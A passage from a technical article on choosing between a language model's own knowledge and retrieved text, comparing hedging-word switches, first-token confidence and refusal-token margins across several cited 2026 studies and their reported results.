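| 50% | 21.3 | 4.4 |
| 75% | 11.4 | 4.1 |
| 99% | 1.5 | 0.7 |

The leads at 99%, and Llama's lead at 75%, are too small to distinguish from zero. Pham and Tran chose the best competitor after seeing the scores, which favours the competitors. But their own system also had advantages, because they gave it the true share, which a real operator would have to estimate, and trained its selector on GRACE questions with the same kinds of inserted error.

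Most of the gain seems to come from the notes. Removing them lowered the score by 21.7 points with Qwen and 14.4 with Llama. Without them, the system was no better than the plain reader with Qwen and worse with Llama. Changing the prior between 0.1 and 0.5 moved the overall score by less than 2 points. The prior matters more at the extremes, but the results are better evidence for asking the model what it knows than for the exact Bayesian adjustment.

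The plain reader was allowed to use its own knowledge but rarely did. On questions that Qwen answered correctly from memory, the plain reader was right 8.2% of the time when given wrong facts, while the full system was right 67.0% of the time. For Llama, the figures were 12.0% and 32.2%. A closed-book switch avoids the same problem with one extra call, whereas this system makes about a dozen. With Qwen, it takes 5.2 seconds per question, compared with 0.07 seconds for the plain reader.

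### Where the gains vanish

The advantage disappears when the model has little useful knowledge. On 1,000 questions about housing law, Qwen's closed-book answers were wrong 60.5% of the time, and the system scored 2.0, while the plain reader scored 11.4. Raising the stated prior to 0.99 increased the system's score to 8.8. On GRACE-style questions of less familiar types, with correct facts but poor closed-book knowledge, the system roughly tied with the plain reader.

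Facts that change are a problem even when the model knows the subject. On 56 questions about organisations, including their owners and chief executives, Qwen's system scored 16.1 points lower than the plain reader when the facts were right. Pham and Tran attribute this to outdated memory and recommend a higher prior for such questions. That would also suit the Kazakhstan example, but an operator would have to know in advance which facts are likely to have changed.

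Neither repeating the request for notes nor checking first-token confidence catches an error that the model makes every time. In one case, all six runs named John Maynard Smith as the doctoral adviser of the biologist Richard Dawkins, so the count of matching notes was as high as it could be, even though Dawkins was a student of Niko Tinbergen.

The selector's probabilities were also poorly calibrated on unfamiliar material. On ClashEval, it gave Llama's answers an average probability of 0.49 when only 18% were right, and setting the prior to the true share of right documents reduced the calibration error only from 0.35 to 0.31. The formula for the prior is exact only if the original probabilities are calibrated. A first-token threshold adjusted for the prior would also require calibrated probabilities, so an operator would need labelled questions from the new material to calibrate the confidence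 score and to estimate how often the texts are right.

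## Hedging words as the switch, compared with first-token confidence

A lexical switch searches a model's answer for hedging markers, such as "probably" or "I am not sure", and changes source if it finds one. It doesn't need token probabilities, so it works with any model that returns text, but most wrong answers contain no marker. Markers are more informative in the reasoning that some models write before their final answer.

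### From a word list to a change of source

The closed-book form has four steps:

1. Ask the question without the supplied text and store the whole answer.
2. Search the answer for every entry on a list of markers.
3. If none appears, keep the closed-book answer.
4. If one appears, use the answer from the supplied text.

The with-text form looks for hedging words in the answer the model gave after reading the text, and returns the closed-book answer if it finds one. Suppose the model reads the old encyclopedia entry and writes "The capital of Australia is probably Melbourne". The switch finds "probably" and returns the closed-book answer, Canberra. Without that word, the switch would keep Melbourne, even if the first token of "Melbourne" had a probability of only 0.55.

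Like a closed-book threshold, a closed-book lexical switch can't detect a conflict. It can only help choose between two answers that already differ.

*TrigReason* (2026) uses hesitation words to switch between models, rather than between the prompt and a model's own knowledge. These words in a small model's reasoning are one of its signals for bringing in a larger model. To build the word list, the researchers had a larger model find hesitant steps in 960 pieces of reasoning, counted the most frequent phrases and chose the final entries by hand.

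### What counts as a hedge

The result depends heavily on the list. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a short one, limited to words that nearly always express doubt. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) also counts words that limit a claim's scope or precision, such as "often" and "roughly". Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, include words of contrast, such as "but" and "while". The three lists disagree on common words:

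| List | "might" | "likely" | "generally" | "I think" | "however" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| *CEDAR-GRPO* | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Nikeghbal and colleagues | yes | no | no | no | yes |

The third list would trigger a switch on "The capital is Canberra, but many people guess Sydney", even though that sentence expresses no doubt. It would also miss the hedge in "probably Melbourne" because it lacks the word "probably". Nikeghbal and colleagues built the list to describe the style of long answers, where such errors matter less.

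The matching method also causes errors. The program searches for each hedge anywhere in the text, including inside longer words, so it finds "may" in "mayor" and "but" in "attributed", and would count any answer containing either word as uncertain. Matching whole words fixes this, but a search that ignores capitals would still find a hedge in "Parliament moved to Canberra in May 1927".

Negation is harder to handle. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* ignores a listed word if a negation such as "not" or "never" appears in the three tokens before it, so that "not clearly" doesn't count as a sign of confidence. But the same rule ignores "maybe" in "I don't know, maybe Canberra", and the list has no entry for "I don't know", so the switch would treat the answer as certain.

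The same program makes no exception for quoted text, because quotations were rare in the answers it analysed. They are likely to be more common when a system answers from documents. If a model quotes a historian who wrote that a town was "probably" founded in 1820, the doubt is the historian's and may concern something other than the answer.

### Markers in ordinary answers

Even careful human readers find few hedges in wrong answers. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. They asked each question in full and again without its main subject, so "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The prompt asked for accurate, concise answers and didn't mention uncertainty.

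Two of the researchers rated the wording of the answers. They counted "I think" and "might" as hedges but put "likely" and "generally" in a middle category with plain statements. Their first ratings agreed moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.498, where 1 is perfect agreement. After rereading the definitions and rating the answers again, they agreed completely.

Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge. The share ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Hedges were still more common in wrong answers (24.7%) than in right ones (11.1%). If $h_w$ and $h_r$ are these two shares, a signal that records only whether a hedge is present has

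$$\text{AUROC} = \frac12 + \frac{h_w-h_r}{2},$$

which gives 0.568. Sadi and colleagues report 0.56 for their three-level ratings.

The questions asked in full most resemble those a closed-book switch would handle. On these, 39.1% of the answers were wrong, and 22.3% of wrong answers and 8.2% of right ones contained a hedge. An answer with a hedge was therefore right about 36% of the time, and one without a hedge about 65%. If errors in memory and text are independent, this switch could beat a fixed choice of source only if the text were right between 36% and 65% of the time. Above 65%, always using the text would be better.

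The incomplete questions show a second weakness of hedging words. Models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of these questions and otherwise guessed what the question was about. Of the wrong guesses, 27.3% contained a hedge, compared with 22.3% of wrong answers to the full questions, a difference that could be due to chance. These hedging rates exclude replies that only asked for clarification, many of which a word list could detect.

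Pham and Tran found a clearer link between wording and accuracy in GRACE. The table covers the part of their system's answer where the model reports its own knowledge, grouped by the marker it used.

| Wording | Qwen: share of answers | Qwen: right | Llama: share of answers | Llama: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 24% | 79.9% | 42% | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 5% | 41.7% | 20% | 51.2% |
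| "Not sure", "possibly" | 4% | 28.3% | 10% | 30.0% |
| No marker | 67% | 58.7% | 29% | 61.1% |

Accuracy falls steadily as the wording becomes less certain, but two-thirds of Qwen's answers had no marker. Those answers contained about 73% of its wrong claims, close to the share Sadi and colleagues found. Ranking the four groups by accuracy gives an AUROC of about 0.62 for Qwen and 0.63 for Llama.

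These results probably overstate how much a model's own hedges would reveal. The notes the model received already contained phrases such as "I am confident" or "I believe", which it could repeat. The model also relied on these phrases. When Pham and Tran labelled every note "I am confident", Llama's score with wrong facts fell from −4.1 to −32.7.

Hedges may also indicate how easily a model's answer can be changed. Nikeghbal and colleagues took multiple-choice questions that seven models had answered correctly and showed each model an argument for a wrong option. Depending on the model, between 17.5% and 97.3% of the answers changed. Answers that later changed had contained more hedges per word than those that didn't. The hedge list included "but" and "however", though, so the difference may partly reflect how much the model had discussed other options.

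### Whether a marker keeps its meaning

A model could use "perhaps" differently from a person and still be useful, as long as it always used the word at the same level of confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models do this, using 13 models and 11 datasets. They told the models to hedge when uncertain and use at most one marker per sentence.

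Confidence in a sentence was the share of the model's other sampled answers to the same question that didn't contradict it, as judged by another model. If 30% contradicted it, confidence was 0.70. A model's confidence level for "perhaps" on a dataset was the average over all its sentences there that contained the word. This method measures agreement among a model's own answers, so a mistake the model repeats still counts as confident.

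Within a dataset, the confidence that went with each marker was fairly stable. Predicting confidence from the marker gave an average error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. On a different dataset, the error rose for every model, to between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. For most models, a marker such as "perhaps" also tended to go with higher confidence on datasets where the model was more accurate.

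The order of the markers seemed to carry over better, but much of the agreement came from one entry, the absence of a hedge, which Liu and Cohan counted as a marker. For most models, the correlation between the rankings on two datasets was at least 0.68. Without that entry, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it barely changed for Qwen3-1.7B. A switch that only checks whether a hedge is present should therefore transfer to new questions better than one that gives "possibly" a lower score than "probably".

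### Markers in reasoning

Some models write out their reasoning before the final answer, and *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) shows that hedges in that reasoning can be a strong signal. The paper tested seven models on three sets of difficult multiple-choice questions and collected 5,455 responses. In 25.4% of the responses, the reasoning contained no hedge, and the answers in this group were right 96.1% of the time.

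They checked the 54 apparent errors in that group by hand and found only eight clear mistakes by the models. The others came from wrong answer keys, format mismatches or ambiguous questions.

A complete absence of hedges in the reasoning is a rare sign of reliability, which is nearly the reverse of the pattern in ordinary final answers, where a hedge is a rare warning. Pandey and colleagues report a gain of 9.2 points when their full system answers 71% of the questions at 89.7% accuracy, which suggests an overall accuracy of about 80.5%. If so, about 95% of the wrong responses contained a hedge somewhere in the reasoning, but so did about 70% of the right ones.

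Responses with a hedge would be right about 75% of the time, compared with 96% for the rest, so a lexical switch could beat always using the same source if the text were right between 75% and 96% of the time. However, the questions came without documents, so nobody has yet shown that the signal works when the model's memory conflicts with a text.

To avoid relying on one fixed list, Pandey and colleagues built a list for each model:

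1. Ask several models for words that express doubt and words that express checking, and keep those that most of them agree on.
2. Collect 90 pieces of reasoning from the target model, without marking its answers right or wrong.
3. Find phrases of one to three words that occur in at least nine of the 90.
4. Use an embedding model, which turns phrases into numerical vectors, to add each phrase to the doubt list or the checking list if it is clearly closer in meaning to one than to the other.

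They then calculate a hedge-to-verify ratio:

$$\text{HVR} = \frac{h}{v+1},$$

where $h$ is the number of hedges and $v$ the number of phrases such as "let me check". Three hedges and no checks give a ratio of 3, while three hedges and two checks give 1. The idea is that doubt matters less if the model then checks its work.

The ratio had an average AUROC of 0.751. Combining it with the model's stated confidence raised the average to 0.790. A method that sampled ten answers and grouped them by meaning had an average of 0.741. Since the ratio is a number, a developer can set a threshold on it, which a simple word match doesn't allow.

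The no-hedge rule's coverage varies greatly by model, from 53.3% of responses for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 4.3% for Qwen3 4B and 0.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For Claude, Gemini and Grok 4.1 Fast, the researchers could see only the provider's summary of the reasoning, so a change in how the provider writes those summaries could change the switch's behaviour even if the model's knowledge stayed the same.

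### Hedges and probabilities on the same answers

The study closest to a direct comparison is an older one, *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024). It counted hedge words in answers from Llama 2 models and calculated the probability of each whole answer. It tested the original models and versions trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. The table gives the AUROC for each signal. In the first five rows, AUROC measures how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones. In the last row, it measures how well the signal separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

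| Questions | Original: probability | Original: hedge count | RLHF: probability | RLHF: hedge count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| SciQA | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| CoQA, with a passage | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| StrategyQA | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| GSM8K | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Mean of the five | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Unanswerable questions (SelfAware) | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.75 |

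After RLHF, probability was clearly better than hedge counts at identifying wrong answers, especially on TriviaQA, where hedge counts were almost useless. This result should carry over fairly well to the first token on short factual answers, because *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) found that first-token entropy predicted correctness nearly as well as the whole-answer average on TriviaQA. The evidence is less informative about first-token confidence on StrategyQA and GSM8K, which require reasoning.

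Hedge words instead work better for questions with no answer, such as what colour of iPhone Einstein preferred. A rule based on them caught nearly half of these questions while wrongly rejecting 10% of the answerable ones. After RLHF, whole-answer probability did no better than guessing, plausibly because the model had learned to say confidently that it couldn't answer.

Hedging words may therefore help a with-text switch detect when a document lacks the answer. But a false document does contain an answer, so this result gives little reason to expect the model to hedge when it copies that answer.

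### When the first token opens a refusal

The first token may begin a refusal instead of an answer, as in some of Llama's replies in GRACE. If "Unfortunately" has a logit of 6, "Canberra" 3 and "Melbourne" 2, with all other tokens negligible, the maximum probability is 0.94. This is well above a threshold of 0.8, but the model is about to write "Unfortunately, I don't have enough information". A closed-book switch would keep this refusal instead of using the text, and a with-text switch would keep it instead of answering from memory.

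A hedge list can miss the same reply, because none of the three lists compared above includes "Unfortunately" or "I don't have enough information". Both kinds of switch would then treat a refusal as a confident answer.

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer a way to detect such replies from the first token. They collected the opening tokens of refusals from ten models and had human annotators check what each one introduced. The final set has 17 tokens: "I", "Sorry", "Unfortunately", "Beyond", "Insufficient", "Impossible", "Unanswerable", "Without", "Unclear", "Ambiguous", "Unknown", "Unsure", "Uncertain", "Unknowable", "Cannot", "Indeterminate" and "Unable".

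They then compare the highest logit outside the set, $z_c$, with the highest logit inside it, $z_a$:

$$\Delta = z_c - z_a = \ln\frac{p_c}{p_a}.$$

A negative margin, such as 3 − 6 = −3 in the example, means that the model is more likely to refuse. The second form holds because both probabilities have the same softmax denominator, so a developer can calculate the margin from the returned log-probabilities if they include both tokens.

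The sign of the margin matched the model's full reply in 97.6% of cases, across ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In most of the exceptions, the reply began like an answer and then turned into a refusal. The margin also separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811, but the models were still more likely to answer than refuse on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

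A switch could check the margin first, treat a negative value as "no answer", and apply its confidence threshold only to the remaining replies. The set of hedging words would need adjusting to the model and prompt, because "I" opens both "I don't know" and "I think it's Canberra", and the set lacks "There", which opened some of Llama's refusals in GRACE. Nguyen and colleagues also tried a larger set that included "The" and "Based", and checked whether a refusal followed within the first ten tokens. Waiting for those tokens would lose some of the speed gained by using only the first.

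### Comparing the two switches

| | Hedging markers | First-token confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | No marker in most wrong answers | A value for every reply, though some replies don't begin with the answer |
| Adjustability | Fixed, unless the system counts markers | Any threshold between 0 and 1 |
| Cost | A complete answer or its reasoning, plus a text search | One pass over the prompt |
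| Access | Any model that returns text | Only models that return token probabilities |
| Effect of training style | Changes how often markers appear | Changes the level of confidence |

A developer can raise or lower a confidence threshold to trade rescued answers against lost ones. With a word list, the developer can only add or remove entries, and the effect of each change is hard to predict. Adding "generally" might flag many correct answers without catching any more errors.

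The extra computation matters little for short answers, since the system has to generate them anyway. It matters more for reasoning, which can take thousands of tokens. But reasoning models are also the least likely to return token probabilities, and their first token often carries little information about the answer. For those models, a list of hedging words may be the only practical choice of the two.

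Training style affects both signals. In Tomani and colleagues' tests, RLHF made Llama 2 more confident, so a threshold chosen before RLHF would no longer fit, although probability became better at ranking answers. Hedge counts became better at finding unanswerable questions but no better at finding wrong answers. Both the word list and the threshold therefore need rechecking when the model changes.

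Prompts can increase hedging. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) compares a plain question prompt with one that tells the model to hedge if it is uncertain. But a hedging prompt may interfere with first-token confidence, because the reply may begin with "I think" or "Probably" instead of the answer. The short-answer instruction that greatly improved token probability in Kim and Kang's tests leaves little room for hedges. A system that uses both signals may therefore need a separate model call for each.

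No published experiment appears to run both switches on the same consistent and conflicting questions, so any comparison of how often they fire and how accurate they are is indirect. The AUROCs of 0.56 for hedges in ordinary answers, 0.75 for the ratio in reasoning and 0.82 for first-token confidence, the last from Gabriel and Wang, can't show which switch works better because they come from different questions, models and prompts. Sadi and colleagues couldn't compare the signals on their own data because the service they used returned no log-probabilities.

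GRACE comes closest to this comparison because it tests models on the same questions with right and wrong facts, although it tests neither switch exactly. Pham and Tran's system has the model state whether the facts conflict with its own knowledge. Qwen reported a conflict on 76.9% of records with wrong facts and 12.7% of those with right ones. For Llama, the rates were 45.6% and 14.2%. As a detector of wrong facts, this statement has an AUROC of about 0.82 for Qwen and 0.66 for Llama, while first-token divergence reached 0.60 for Llama. When the facts were wrong and the model reported a conflict, the answer from its own knowledge was right 63.6% of the time for Qwen and 43.8% for Llama. With Llama, asking directly about conflict detected wrong facts slightly better than first-token divergence did, but the model also had notes from six earlier runs, and divergence is not the same as first-token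 confidence.
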